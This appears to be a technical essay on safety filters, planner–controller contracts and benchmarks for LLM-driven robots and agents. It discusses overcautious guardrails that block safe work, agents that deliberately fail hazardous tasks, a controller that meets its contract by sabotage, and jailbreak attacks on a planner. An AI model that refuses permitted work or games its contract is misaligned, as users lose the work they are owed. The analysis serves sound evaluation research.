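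Measured loop rates depend heavily on how a loop is defined. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts only identical calls on at least three consecutive turns, and reports such loops in 12.4% of one model's test runs. Counting alternating calls as well would raise this figure. An agent can also loop while trying to stop, because declaring failure requires a working connection to someone who can receive the message. In one run, the agent tried to give up, got no response, and tried again in the same words.

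*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found repeated calls in four of seven older models. One of them, Llama-3.1, got stuck in a loop even on the ordinary, legitimate task. Each model ran that task only once, so the paper shows that such loops occur but can't establish how often they do.

### Language-model planners that replan after a refusal

A robot's language-model planner can receive detailed reasons when its plan is rejected. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to plan missions such as finding out why communications are down after a storm. The planner has an incomplete map of places and the connections between them. Before the robot moves, a validator checks whether the map contains a path to each destination. If a path is missing, the validator names the unreachable place and suggests where to explore. The software adds this feedback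 to the planner's history and notifies the user after a fixed number of failed attempts.

The planner made an average of 6.6 model queries per mission in simulation and 8.3 on a real robot. These figures include ordinary replanning when the map changed, and the paper doesn't count refusals or loops separately. The failures in simulation instead occurred when the planner declared the mission complete after inspecting the first of two radio towers.

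*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a later system that checks such plans for hazards. A separate language model turns general rules, such as avoiding hazardous areas, into logical formulas about the current map, such as "never go to the construction area". RoboGuard passes a plan that satisfies the formulas. If a plan violates them, RoboGuard's algorithm returns the formulas instead.

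The paper proves that the resulting plan satisfies these safety formulas whatever the planner proposes. But a robot that stands still also satisfies "never go to the construction area", and the formula doesn't provide a route to the goal. RoboGuard let all the harmless test tasks through, but the experiments don't measure how often a planner finds a safe plan after a refusal.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, tested SPINE and RoboGuard together and found that a plan can omit the dangerous part of a route. SPINE's plan may be only "go to the laboratory". RoboGuard approves it because it names no forbidden place, although the shortest route leads through the construction area. This happened in two of 14 test cases. In two others RoboGuard blocked a visible hazard, five were safe, and five ended in errors because the two programs used different formats for the "inspect" command.

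Hiding the robot's route from the planner can also cause livelock. If a lower layer stops the robot at the construction area and reports only that the plan has failed, the planner has no information that rules out "go to the laboratory" and may send the robot there again.

GARV expands each command into the routes the navigation software might take. It searches combinations of the robot's location, the safety monitor's state, and the current command. If every route is safe, GARV certifies the plan. Otherwise, it returns a dangerous route as a counterexample. If the navigation software can be made to follow a particular route, GARV can instead return the lowest-weight safe route that still carries out the commands in order.

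Das and colleagues generated 30 maps with a hazard on the shortest route. GARV found a safe route on 17 maps when allowed no extra steps for a detour, 27 when allowed two, and 28 when allowed four, for a total of 72 successes in 90 tests. A much simpler method, which deletes the forbidden place and searches for the shortest remaining path, did equally well in all 90. GARV's more elaborate search is useful for rules that depend on history, such as "visit the checkpoint before entering this area".

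When GARV finds a safe route, the planner doesn't need to replan, so the two layers can't cycle between proposals and refusals. But GARV needs the map, the destination and control over the route, much like the filter that enforced a deadline. In the other 18 tests, the planner would have had to replan. The paper's design includes replanning, but the experiments don't test it, so they don't show how often it converges.

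Such rerouting is rare. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that nearly all the enforcement systems it covers respond to an unsafe action by blocking it, logging it and continuing, or aborting the task. One system, Agent-C, replaces the unsafe call with a permitted one. None of the systems builds a new section of the plan that obeys all the rules and continues towards the goal.

Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026) measured repeated replanning in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*. GPT-5 planned how several robots should assemble a product, and a verifier searched each plan for violations of safety rules, such as "move this part before that one" or "never do these two things at once". If the verifier found a violation, it returned the plan to GPT-5 with the violated rule and a sequence of events leading to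 the violation. GPT-5 could repair a plan up to five times. The team ran 20 trials in each of three scenarios.

| Robots | Safety rules | Rules satisfied without the verifier | Rules satisfied with it | Mean repair attempts | Trials that ended with a safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 17 or 18 of 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 15 to 18 of 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 86.3% | 3.9 | 9 to 17 of 20 |

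The paper doesn't report the last column, but its percentages imply these limits if they count every rule in every trial. Four rules and 20 trials give 80 results, so 86.3% compliance means 11 violations. One plan can violate at most four rules, so between three and 11 trials ended with an unsafe plan.

The counterexamples helped, but the process didn't always converge within five repairs. Larger problems needed more repairs, and average verification time rose from 0.1 seconds with two robots to 25 seconds with four. Lim and colleagues leave a formal analysis of convergence to future work and don't report how often GPT-5 repeated a plan the verifier had already rejected.

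Such a return is possible even with precise reasons. GPT-5 might correct the order of two movements but cause two robots to use the assembly station at once. If it then separates the robots by restoring the old order, the first violation comes back. Software can prevent exact repetition by storing rejected plans and refusing them if they recur. With finitely many plans, the process must then end, as it does when the delivery robot permanently excludes refused routes. But four robots and six parts allow so many plans that a planner could use all five repairs on new unsafe ones.

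## Contracts under which planner and controller make progress together

Feedback after a refusal helps only if the planner then sends a request the controller can carry out, and the controller carries it out before the planner's next decision. Engineers can write both obligations into the layers' contracts. Takayama and colleagues give such a pair of contracts and prove that together they guarantee the system reaches its goal.

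### Two handshakes and a settling time

The planner runs at fixed intervals. At step k it measures the state, computes a plan using a simplified model and sends a reference rₖ, such as a waypoint, which stays the same until the next step. The controller runs continuously between steps.

The planner's contract assumes that each new measurement differs from the model's prediction by at most ε_E. It makes two guarantees:

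- |rₖ − rₖ₋₁| ≤ r̄, so the reference never jumps by more than r̄.
- After k steps, the distance to the goal is at most β(d₀, k) + ε_T. Here d₀ is the starting distance, β shrinks to zero as k grows, and ε_T is a remaining error that depends on ε_E.

The controller's contract assumes bounded disturbances and reference steps of at most r̄. It guarantees that the machine stays safe throughout each interval and ends it within ε_L of the reference.

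The contracts fit together if two implications hold, which the paper calls handshakes. In the downward handshake, the planner's limit on reference steps satisfies the controller's assumption about them. In the upward handshake, accurate tracking during one interval satisfies the planner's assumption that its prediction will be accurate at the next step. The timing must also satisfy T ≥ τ, where T is the interval between references and τ is the settling time, the longest the controller can need to get close to a new reference and stay there.

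Suppose the delivery robot's controller needs up to three seconds to settle within 10 cm of a waypoint 2 m away, and the planner's model tolerates errors of up to 10 cm. If the planner sends waypoints at most 2 m apart, one every four seconds, both handshakes and the timing condition hold. If it sends them 6 m apart, or one every second, the robot may still be moving towards one waypoint when the next plan begins, and the model's prediction could be wrong by metres. The robot might still reach the dock, but the proof would no longer guarantee that it does.

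### The reference governor

A safety filter between the controller and the motors changes the motor commands, which can make the machine track its reference less accurately than the engineers proved. The planner's assumption then fails. Takayama and colleagues therefore put their filter, the reference governor, in front of the tracking controller, leaving the controller and its proof unchanged. The governor receives the planner's reference r and passes on its own reference v, which moves towards r only as fast as safety allows.

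Let e be the difference between the machine's output and v, and let V(e) = eᵀPe measure the size of this error. While v stays still, the controller makes V fall until it is below a small level V̄, where disturbances can keep it. Let Γ(v) be the largest level of V at which no error can take the machine past its limits. The governor moves v according to

v̇ = κ · max(0, Γ(v) − V(e)) · ρ(r, v),

where κ is a constant and ρ points mainly towards r, with a small push away from the limits.

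For a robot driving straight at a wall 10 m away, V can be e², which makes Γ(v) equal to (10 − v)². Suppose the planner requests a point 12 m away, behind the wall, and the robot is 1 m behind v. With κ = 0.2 and the small push ignored, v moves forward at 0.6 m/s when it is at 8 m, where Γ is 4 and V is 1. If the robot is still 1 m behind when v reaches 9 m, Γ and V are both 1, and v stops. Once the robot has closed half the gap, V is 0.25 and v moves forward again at 0.15 m/s. The rule is overly cautious here because V is the same whether the robot lags behind v or overshoots it, though a lagging robot is in no danger from the wall ahead.

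The safety proof concerns the moment when V(e) = Γ(v). The governor then holds v still, so Γ is constant. Since V is above V̄, the controller makes it fall, so V cannot rise past Γ. This holds for every r, because r enters the formula only through ρ, and the factor multiplying ρ is zero at that moment.

The proof needs Γ(v) to be greater than V̄ for every v that the governor can apply, and the paper assumes this. Suppose disturbances can push the robot 5 cm away from v. If the robot were exactly at v, the formula alone would let v move all the way to the wall, and a disturbance could then push the robot into it. Engineers therefore have to stop v earlier, for example at 9.9 m.

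The controller's contract assumes a limit on reference steps, but the safety proof never uses it. Two separate contracts would express this better. The safety contract would assume only the disturbance bound, and the tracking contract would assume both the disturbance bound and the step limit. An engineer who replaces the planner could then see that only the tracking contract needs rechecking.

### Why the distance to the goal shrinks

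The framework's planner uses model predictive control. At each step it searches for the lowest-cost sequence of future references and sends only the first. The cost of the best sequence serves the same purpose as the rank on the hospital map. With a perfect model, this cost falls at every step by an amount that depends on the distance to the goal. A prediction error of up to ε_E can raise it by at most Lε_E, where L limits how steeply the cost changes with the state. The cost therefore keeps falling at least until the machine is near the goal.

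For example, suppose each step halves the robot's distance to the dock, but prediction errors can add 10 cm:

dₖ₊₁ ≤ dₖ/2 + 0.1.

From 4 m away, the robot is within 25 cm after seven steps. The bound approaches 20 cm but never falls below it, so it cannot guarantee a task that requires 15 cm, however many steps the robot takes. The framework therefore requires ε_T to be smaller than the tolerance the task allows. To meet a tighter tolerance, engineers need a more accurate controller, a better model or a planner that corrects errors faster.

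The planner must also find a plan at every step. Each layer's guarantee depends on an earlier guarantee from the other, as in the proof that the delivery robot finishes every leg. If a plan exists now, the reference step is within its limit. The controller then settles before the next measurement, so the prediction error is small, and the planner starts the next step from a state in which a plan exists.

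As printed, the progress proof bounds the distance to the goal only at the planner's sampling times. The paper's definition of progress requires the system to stay near the goal at all later times, so engineers also need a limit on how far it can move away between sampling times.

If the planner finds no plan, it sends the previous reference again. This step has length zero, so it satisfies the limit r̄, and the controller tracks the repeated reference as accurately as any other. Both handshakes and the timing condition still hold, but the distance to the goal is no longer guaranteed to shrink. The fallback does not ensure that the planner will find a plan again, and Takayama and colleagues note that the system stays safe but progress is suspended until it does.

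### A battery and a supercapacitor

The paper tests the framework on a simulated energy store, in which a battery and a supercapacitor share a direct-current line. The planner sets the battery's current every half second to bring its charge to a target. The controller uses the supercapacitor, which reacts faster than the battery, to keep the line's voltage near 400 V.

The voltage must stay between 380 and 420 V, and the supercapacitor's current within 12 A in either direction. In the simulation, the voltage starts 0.3 V too high, a load rises to about 5 A within 0.3 seconds, and an unknown disturbance acts on the supercapacitor. The voltage stays between 400.0 and 400.3 V. V(e) peaks at 5.73, while Γ(v) never falls below 12.1. The battery reaches its target charge of 5 ampere-seconds after about 3.8 seconds, or eight planning steps.

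The timing condition is less secure than it appears. The paper calculates a settling time of 0.43 seconds, which leaves a margin of 13% in the half-second interval. But the formula contains a constant for how much an error can grow before it shrinks, which the team set to 29.2 to fit a simulated run. The published controller settings imply a value of about 70, which raises the settling time to 0.48 seconds. That still fits in the interval, but with a margin of less than 5%.

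The calculation also proves less than the contract needs, showing only that the combined error in the voltage and its rate of change is below 4.82 after the settling time. The contract's tolerance for the voltage is 0.013 V. In the simulations, the error did reach the much smaller region in time, after 0.34 seconds in a test with a fixed reference and after 0.23 seconds in the full system. The example shows the battery reaching its target but doesn't check the framework's final inequality, because the paper gives no number for the tolerance on the battery's charge.

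The example also departs from the principle that the controller alone ensures safety. Its governor filters only the voltage reference, and the planner's request for battery current goes straight to the battery's control loop. If a different planner requested 20 A while the load drew 5 A, the supercapacitor would have to absorb the other 15 A to keep the voltage constant, and 15 A is more than its limit. The planner in the paper never requests this, because its constraints forbid it. To make the controller safe under any planner, engineers would have to filter the battery current request too.

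When the reference is frozen, a battery keeps charging at its last current and can overshoot its target, whereas a robot holding its last waypoint comes to rest. The paper treats the limits on stored charge as soft, and only the planner enforces them.

If a language model replaced the planner, a simple limiter could keep its reference steps below r̄, and software could compare each measurement with the model's prediction. Neither would make the references lead to the goal. The framework relies on the falling cost of the best plan to do that, and calculating this cost requires the goal and a model of how to reach it.

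### Two warnings that take turns

A robot or car also needs surroundings that give it a chance to move. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, show how easily an engineer can make the assumption about those surroundings too weak. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic for conditions that hold at the start, always, or infinitely often. Their example is an automatic emergency brake, adapted from a case study by Zhang and colleagues.

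A supervisor receives the distance to an obstacle and two signals. The urgent signal is on at distances up to 10 m, the warning signal is on between 10 and 15 m, and both are off beyond 15 m. The supervisor orders the car to stop when the urgent signal is on, to slow down when the warning signal is on unless the car has already stopped, and to move when both are off. It guarantees that it will order movement infinitely often if the road is clear often enough.

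Zhang and colleagues assumed that each signal goes off infinitely often. The following run satisfies that assumption.

| Second | Distance | Urgent | Warning | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m | on | off | stops |
| 2 | 12 m | off | on | stays stopped |
| 3 | 8 m | on | off | stays stopped |
| 4 | 12 m | off | on | stays stopped |

If the obstacle keeps moving back and forth like this, each signal goes off every other second and the car never moves again. With □◇ for "infinitely often", U for urgent and W for warning, the weak assumption is

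□◇¬U ∧ □◇¬W,

and the supervisor needs

□◇(¬U ∧ ¬W).

Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both signals are off together infinitely often.

An engineer could instead strengthen the assumption about one signal. Suppose the urgent signal turns off infinitely often, but at unpredictable moments. A formula in the paper shows that the warning signal must then eventually stay off forever to guarantee that both are off together infinitely often. Hardly any road satisfies that, so the joint assumption is far more realistic.

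The progress argument for the car is no longer circular. The road is clear infinitely often, so the supervisor commands movement infinitely often, and the vehicle follows each command within a second. The vehicle's contract guarantees that its next speed will be within 0.5 m/s of the commanded speed. This is a safety property with a deadline, and it ensures that repeated commands to move produce repeated movement, without a liveness guarantee in the contract.

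### Conditions that neither contract mentions

Narter and colleagues extend the program Pacti to combine such contracts automatically. When Pacti combines the supervisor's contract with the vehicle's, it eliminates the commands that pass between them and derives a further condition on the road, that the obstacle must be at least 20 m away whenever both signals are off.

The condition comes from a mismatch between the two contracts. In moving mode, the vehicle accepts only commands of at least 2 m/s, but with the obstacle 18 m away, the supervisor may command 1.8 m/s. Neither contract is wrong by itself, and testing each component under its own assumptions would not reveal the problem.

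This computed assumption excludes all distances between 15 and 20 m, because both signals are off at every distance above 15 m. A car that gradually approaches an obstacle will enter this range, and the combined contract then guarantees nothing, not even safe braking. It is better to change the design, for example by having the supervisor order at least 2 m/s in moving mode.

The program can also compute what a missing component must do. Suppose the vehicle is fixed and the engineers want a supervisor that leaves at least 1 m to the obstacle after the next second and that drives at 1.5 m/s or more infinitely often when the road is clear. The vehicle's speed may differ from the command by 0.5 m/s. With d for the distance in metres and u for the command in metres per second, the program gives these two conditions for the supervisor:

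- Always, u ≤ d − 1.5.
- Infinitely often, the road is clear and u ≥ 2.

It also keeps the vehicle's requirements for commands. Any supervisor that satisfies the resulting contract meets the target when combined with this vehicle, and the existing supervisor satisfies the contract. The two computations together took a median of 0.93 seconds.

In a layered system, engineers could use the same operation to derive the planner's contract from the task and the controller's contract. The results are sound but often stricter than necessary, so an engineer may reject a planner that would have worked. In tests on random formulas, the program gave no unsound answers in 16,000 classifications, but only 35.3% of the sufficient conditions it computed for nontrivial problems were exact.

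### Computing what the planner must do

Narter and colleagues start from contracts that engineers have already written. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions directly from a map of the possible moves and a requirement on the run. Their game has two players, the system and its environment. For a layered robot, the controller can be the system, and the planner its environment. An assumption about the planner then has to meet three conditions:

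- It is **sufficient** if the controller can meet the requirement under it from every state where the two layers could do so by cooperating.
- It is **implementable** if the planner can satisfy it whatever the controller does.
- It is **permissive** if it excludes no run that meets the requirement.

The computed assumptions use the same three kinds of condition as the strategy templates but apply them to the planner. Sending the robot into a storeroom that locks behind it is an unsafe move. If the robot must eventually stay in one ward for good, moves out of that ward are co-live. Moves towards a goal belong to live groups.

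The algorithm again finds live groups by working outwards from the goal, but it now distinguishes between the two layers. In each round, it first adds every place from which the controller can force its way into the current set without the planner's help. It then adds places that need one helpful move by the planner, and these moves form a live group. On the hospital map, the planner gets the same two conditions as in the strategy template.

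The algorithm first adds the places where the controller can reach the goal without the planner's help, which keeps the assumption about the planner permissive. A simpler version puts conditions on the planner even there, and this can exclude runs that succeed. Grouping moves also keeps the assumption permissive. If doors A and B both lead to the dock, the planner has to use at least one of them again and again. Requiring both would exclude a planner that always delivers through door A.

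Permissiveness matters most when the planner has a task of its own. Suppose the controller needs the robot to end up for good in either of two neighbouring rooms, and the planner needs it to end up in the first. Assuming that the planner keeps sending the robot into the second room, where the controller can hold it, is enough for the controller to succeed, but it prevents the planner from ever completing its own task. The permissive assumption, that the planner sends the robot out of the two rooms only finitely often, allows both layers to succeed.

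These assumptions are not the weakest possible. An earlier method by Chatterjee and colleagues minimizes the restrictions in its assumptions, which is NP-hard. Anand and colleagues do not require this, so their algorithm runs in time that grows at most with the fourth power of the number of places on the map.

After computing such an assumption, an engineer still has to make the planner satisfy it. If the planner is a search program, the engineer may be able to prove that it does. No finite test can show that a neural network makes a move infinitely often, so the engineer would need to enforce the condition with a shield that counts missed opportunities, or replace it with a deadline.

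### Keeping a controller running long enough

A planner also needs assumptions about the controller. Schmuck and colleagues mention an air-traffic planner that orders an aircraft to land. The planner assumes that the landing manoeuvre eventually puts the aircraft on the ground, without modelling the flaps and engines. They express this assumption with a live edge, the fairness condition that also described the blocked door. Under this condition, if the planner requests the manoeuvre infinitely often, the manoeuvre succeeds infinitely often.

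The guarantee of a live edge can be too strong when the planner can interrupt the controller. Suppose the delivery robot needs 20 seconds to climb a ramp, and the planner switches every 10 seconds between a controller that climbs the ramp and one that returns to the foot. The planner requests the climb infinitely often, so under a live edge the robot would eventually reach the top, but it actually drives up and down the lower half forever.

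A **persistent live group** expresses a weaker assumption, that the robot reaches a controller's target if the planner keeps that controller running for long enough. This guarantees nothing if the planner switches controllers every ten seconds, so a planner designed under this assumption has to let the robot finish its climb. The settling time in Takayama and colleagues' framework serves a similar purpose but specifies "long enough" in seconds.

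The form of the assumption also affects how hard it is to compute a plan. Schmuck and colleagues show that persistent live groups, like live edges, avoid the NP-complete problem that ordinary live groups can cause. Engineers can run into this problem unintentionally, because combining components that each have live edges can produce live groups. Computing one plan for ten robots may therefore be much harder than computing ten separate plans, even if each robot's guarantee is simple.

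### Satisfying a contract by sabotage

A component can satisfy a contract of the form "if A, then G" by making A false. Suppose the delivery robot's controller guarantees infinitely many deliveries if the planner confirms routes infinitely often. Suppose also that the planner confirms a new route only after the controller reports an arrival. A controller that never reports an arrival will get no further confirmations. The assumption is then false, so the controller satisfies its contract without delivering anything.

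Here one layer prevents the other from cooperating, whereas in the other case each layer waits for the other. A program that searches for any controller satisfying the contract may return one that does this, though no engineer would write it on purpose. Anand and colleagues give a small game in which the assumption requires a certain move infinitely often, but the system can prevent that move. Every strategy for the system then counts as winning, including those that never meet the original requirement.

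One remedy is to require implementable assumptions, which here means assumptions the planner can satisfy whatever the controller does. "The planner confirms routes infinitely often" is not implementable, because a controller that never reports arrivals can prevent it. The engineer can replace it with "if the controller reports arrivals infinitely often, the planner confirms routes infinitely often". If the controller never reports arrivals, this new assumption still holds, and the controller violates its contract by not delivering.

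Live groups have this conditional form and restrict only the planner's moves. Schmuck and colleagues likewise point out that most of the progress assumptions they study restrict only the environment, so the system cannot falsify them.

The emergency brake shows that a contract can hide this problem. Its contract assumes that both signals are off together infinitely often. Whether they are depends on the distance to an obstacle, which the contract treats as an external input, although on a real road the car's own driving changes it. If the car stops 8 m behind a parked lorry, the urgent signal may stay on for ever. The assumption is then false, and the car satisfies its contract by staying where it is. Stopping is correct, but nothing in the contract implies that the car will ever continue. A planner would have to take it round the lorry.

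Engineers can also keep the assumption unchanged and instead require the controller to always leave the planner some way to satisfy it. This rules out a controller that permanently cuts the connection to the planner. It still allows a controller that could send a report at any time but never does, unless the controller must also make progress.

### Safe parts first, progress last

A similar condition is central to supervisory control, a branch of control theory for systems that move between discrete states. A supervisor is **non-blocking** if the system can still complete the task from every state it can reach under that supervisor. This doesn't ensure that the system completes the task, just as the shield on the hospital map kept the goal reachable without ensuring that the system reached it.

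Engineers already have methods for building non-blocking supervisors one component at a time. Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025), in *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, extend one of them to liveness. Their system consists of several components that share some events. In each round, their program does the following:

1. It selects some of the components and reduces the goal to the part that concerns them.
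2. It computes the most permissive controller that keeps these components in states from which they can still achieve the reduced goal. For this step only, it treats events shared with the remaining components as if the controller could prevent them.
3. It puts the shared events back, with each unwanted one leading to a dead end, so that later rounds have to avoid it.
4. It simplifies the result and returns it to the collection as a single component.

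All the controllers from these rounds enforce only safety. They keep the goal achievable but don't pursue it, because a most permissive controller exists for keeping the goal achievable but does not always exist for pursuing it. In the last round, the program computes a single controller that pursues the full goal and runs together with the others.

The simplification step, which merges states that differ only in a component's internal events, worked for non-blocking supervisors but failed for liveness. In the paper's example, merging created a loop in which one internal event could repeat forever, although the real component cannot do this. No controller could then achieve the goal in the simplified system, even though one existed for the original. Gagliardi and colleagues solve this by listing the events in such loops and assuming in later rounds that they do not go on forever.

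With this correction, the largest system in the example that needed a computed controller had five states, compared with 22 when the program combined all the components at once. In larger tests, the method solved problems up to 1,000 times larger than the same software could solve without dividing them. The program can split the safety work into small parts and finish each separately, but to compute the controller that pursues the goal, it still needs a model of all the components together, though a much simplified one.

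## Measuring systems that are safe but do not finish their tasks

Few planners come with a contract that engineers can check, so engineers usually have to test how often the whole system finishes its task. A test that reports only a safety rate, the share of runs in which the system broke no safety rule, can easily miss unfinished tasks. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its charger has a safety rate of 100% but delivers nothing.

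### Four outcomes of a run

Each run is safe or unsafe, and finished or unfinished. This table uses invented numbers for two robots that each attempt 100 deliveries.

| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and finished | 88 | 20 |
| Safe and unfinished | 7 | 75 |
| Unsafe and finished | 4 | 1 |
| Unsafe and unfinished | 1 | 4 |
| **Safety rate** | 95% | 95% |
| **Completion rate** | 92% | 21% |

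The safety rates are equal, but robot B delivers few parcels, so it has more unsafe attempts for the same number of safe deliveries. At these rates, robot A needs about 1,140 attempts to make 1,000 safe deliveries, and about 57 of those attempts are unsafe. Robot B needs 5,000 attempts, and 250 of them are unsafe.

Reporting both the safety rate and the completion rate still does not show how many runs were both safe and finished. Suppose a robot is safe in 80 of 100 runs and finishes 80 of 100. If it finishes by taking dangerous shortcuts, all 20 unsafe runs may be among the finished ones, which leaves 60 runs that are both safe and finished. If the 20 unsafe runs are the same 20 that it failed to finish, there are 80. In general, with a safety rate s and a completion rate c, the share of runs that are both safe and finished lies between s + c − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller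 of s and c. Evaluators need to record both results for each run to find the exact share.

Whether a task counts as unfinished also depends on when the test ends, so every completion rate is relative to a limit on time or attempts. A car that waits two minutes at a dark traffic signal, as many did in San Francisco, fails a test with a one-minute limit but may pass one with a ten-minute limit.

### Agents that do little harm because they do little

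*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine designs for language-model agents in simulated homes. The language model plans steps such as "find the vase", and a low-level controller carries them out. The benchmark has 750 tasks, including 50 long tasks with a hidden hazard. In one, the agent has to cook a potato on the stove and then water a houseplant. To be safe, it must turn off the burner within two steps of turning it on.

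These are the results for five of the designs on the long tasks, all using GPT-4.

| Agent | Finished safely | Finished unsafely | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARMA | 70% | 11% | 19% |
| ProgPrompt | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Lota-Bench | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| ReAct | 4% | 8% | 88% |
| CoELA | 2% | 2% | 96% |

CoELA finished almost no tasks, and half of those it did finish were completed unsafely, compared with about one in seven for KARMA. If the benchmark reported only unsafe completions, CoELA would still look best, with 2% against KARMA's 11%.

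The last column combines two of the four outcomes. An agent that leaves the burner on and never gets to the houseplant counts as unfinished, just like one that does nothing. GPT-4 judged the results, and its judgments matched those of human raters on about 91% of the long tasks they checked. This is accurate enough to distinguish KARMA from CoELA, but not ProgPrompt from Lota-Bench.

An agent may also fail at a dangerous task on purpose. To estimate how often this happens, Yin and colleagues compared agents' performance on 300 openly hazardous tasks, such as breaking a vase, and 300 safe tasks of similar length. If a hypothetical agent never refused and finished 80% of the safe tasks but 60% of the hazardous ones, the method would attribute the difference of 20 percentage points to deliberate failure. For every agent, refusals and deliberate failures together were less common than planning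 failures.

This estimate assumes that the two sets of tasks are equally hard for the planner. Their similar average lengths, 5.03 and 5.12 steps, are only rough evidence for this. A low rate of harm can also result from poor planning. The PCA-EVAL agent did relatively little damage on the hazardous tasks because its plans repeated meaningless steps, even though the controller could carry out 85% of the steps it planned.

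### The same agent with and without a guardrail

To measure how a safety layer affects task completion, researchers have to run the same planner on the same tasks with and without it. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) did this with an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the guardrail was another language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which judged each action before the computer carried it out. The guardrail has no proof of correctness, so it is an uncertified safety filter.

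The benchmark contains 45 tasks with a hazard, adapted from 40 ordinary tasks that the agent could already complete. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds the history of other sites. Deleting everything fulfils the request but destroys data the user wanted to keep. Each task has a safe solution, and a program checks the final state of the computer for both success and damage.

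When the guardrail blocked an action, it gave the agent a short reason, and the agent could propose another action. If the guardrail blocked three proposals in the same situation, the run ended and counted as unsuccessful.

| Outcome | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Finished unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after three refusals | – | 2 (4.4%) |

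Whether these results show an improvement depends on the measure. The number of completed runs fell from 45 to 43. The number of safe runs rose from 28 to 30, if the two stopped runs did no damage before they ended. The number of safe completions didn't change.

The number of safe completions stayed the same because two changes cancelled out. With the guardrail, one run that had been unsafe finished safely, while one that had finished safely stopped. The other run that stopped had previously finished unsafely. Only three of 45 results changed, and rerunning an agent can change a few results even without a guardrail, so the study doesn't establish that the guardrail affected safe completion.

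The guardrail changed so little partly because it often misjudged single actions in the hazardous tasks. It labelled each of 324 test actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and was right 79.9% of the time. But on the 58 actions from runs of the hazardous tasks, it was right only half the time. People had labelled 31 of those 58 as allowed, so a guardrail that allowed everything would have been right 53% of the time.

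A filter that only refuses can make an unsafe run safe, but it cannot finish the task. Even a perfect one would only have stopped the 17 unsafe runs, and safe completions would have stayed at 28 unless the agent then found the safe solutions.

### Separate tests for harmful and harmless tasks

Ravichandran and colleagues also tested a planner with and without their guardrail, RoboGuard, but measured safety and completion on different tasks. For safety, they wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, and tried each version in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per attack method. For completion, they used ten harmless tasks, such as finding an object or inspecting a safe area. RoboGuard refuses a plan by returning its safety formulas in place of the plan.

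The planner, which used GPT-4o, rejected nearly all harmful requests that were made directly. The strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard made the planner accept 92.3% of them. RoboGuard reduced this rate to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attackers could observe RoboGuard's internal state and adapt. The planner completed all the harmless tasks with and without RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded in all trials without RoboGuard and in none with it, and the robot again completed all ten harmless tasks.

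Refusing is the right result for a harmful request, so a robot that never moves would get a perfect score on that part of the test. Only the ten harmless tasks distinguish RoboGuard from such a robot. Ten is a small sample, since a guardrail that wrongly blocked one harmless task in four on average would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

The harmless tasks also leave out the hardest cases, in which the robot can do something useful either safely or dangerously. For example, the robot might be asked to fetch something from a laboratory when the shortest route leads through a construction area.

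In another experiment, the team removed RoboGuard's step-by-step reasoning, and the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Without that reasoning, RoboGuard missed some necessary formulas and produced some incorrect ones. An incorrect formula can block a harmless plan, but the experiment measured only successful attacks, so its safety rate leaves out any harmless plans that were blocked.

### Three causes of lost completion

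Suppose a robot with a safety filter does not deliver its parcel. There are three possible reasons:

- The task was impossible to do safely, for example because every route led through a closed ward.
- The filter was too cautious and refused part of a safe route.
- The filter would have passed a safe route, but the planner never requested it after the first refusal.

Engineers can separate these causes by searching a complete map for a safe route and then submitting it to the filter one step at a time. If the search finds no route, the task was impossible. If the filter rejects a step, it was too cautious. If the filter accepts every step, the planner failed to find the route. Running the planner without the filter then helps show whether it failed to adapt to the filter or could not have done the task anyway.

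*Impossible tasks.* GARV, the program by Das and colleagues that searches for safe routes, does the first part of this check. Its tests on generated maps show that a task may seem impossible only because detours are limited. GARV found no safe route on 13 maps when allowed no extra steps, but it found one on 11 of them when allowed four extra steps.

Das and colleagues also wrote 16 small cases by hand, and GARV distinguished three kinds of failure among them. It found a safe route in 11 cases and none in two. In another case, the robot could not carry out the plan even if it ignored safety. In the remaining two, GARV could not make the navigation software follow a particular route, so finding a safe one would not have helped.

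Some failures, such as the format errors between SPINE and RoboGuard, have none of the three causes. The paper leaves these cases out of its safety results, which is reasonable because they produced no verdict. A completion rate should count them as failures, since the user doesn't get the task done.

The clearest example of filters that are too cautious comes from *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026). Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is both choosing 1. If each agent has its own filter, and each filter must account for anything the other agent might do, both filters permit only 0. The team can then never choose 1 and 0, a safe combination that may earn the highest reward. If the second agent's filter guarantees that the second agent always chooses 0, the first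 agent's filter can permit 1.

The same problem occurs in Pressure Plate, one of the six simulated tasks in the study. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through the doors to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary filter has to preserve that way back even if the other two agents step off their plates at any time, so it keeps the runner out of both doorways and the areas beyond them. The runner then cannot reach the goal, however well it plans.

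A contract solves this by requiring the two holders to stay on their plates until the runner arrives. The filters enforce this requirement, so the runner's filter can treat it as given. The runner can then reach the goal under the same safety rule, which shows that the task was possible and the ordinary filter was too restrictive.

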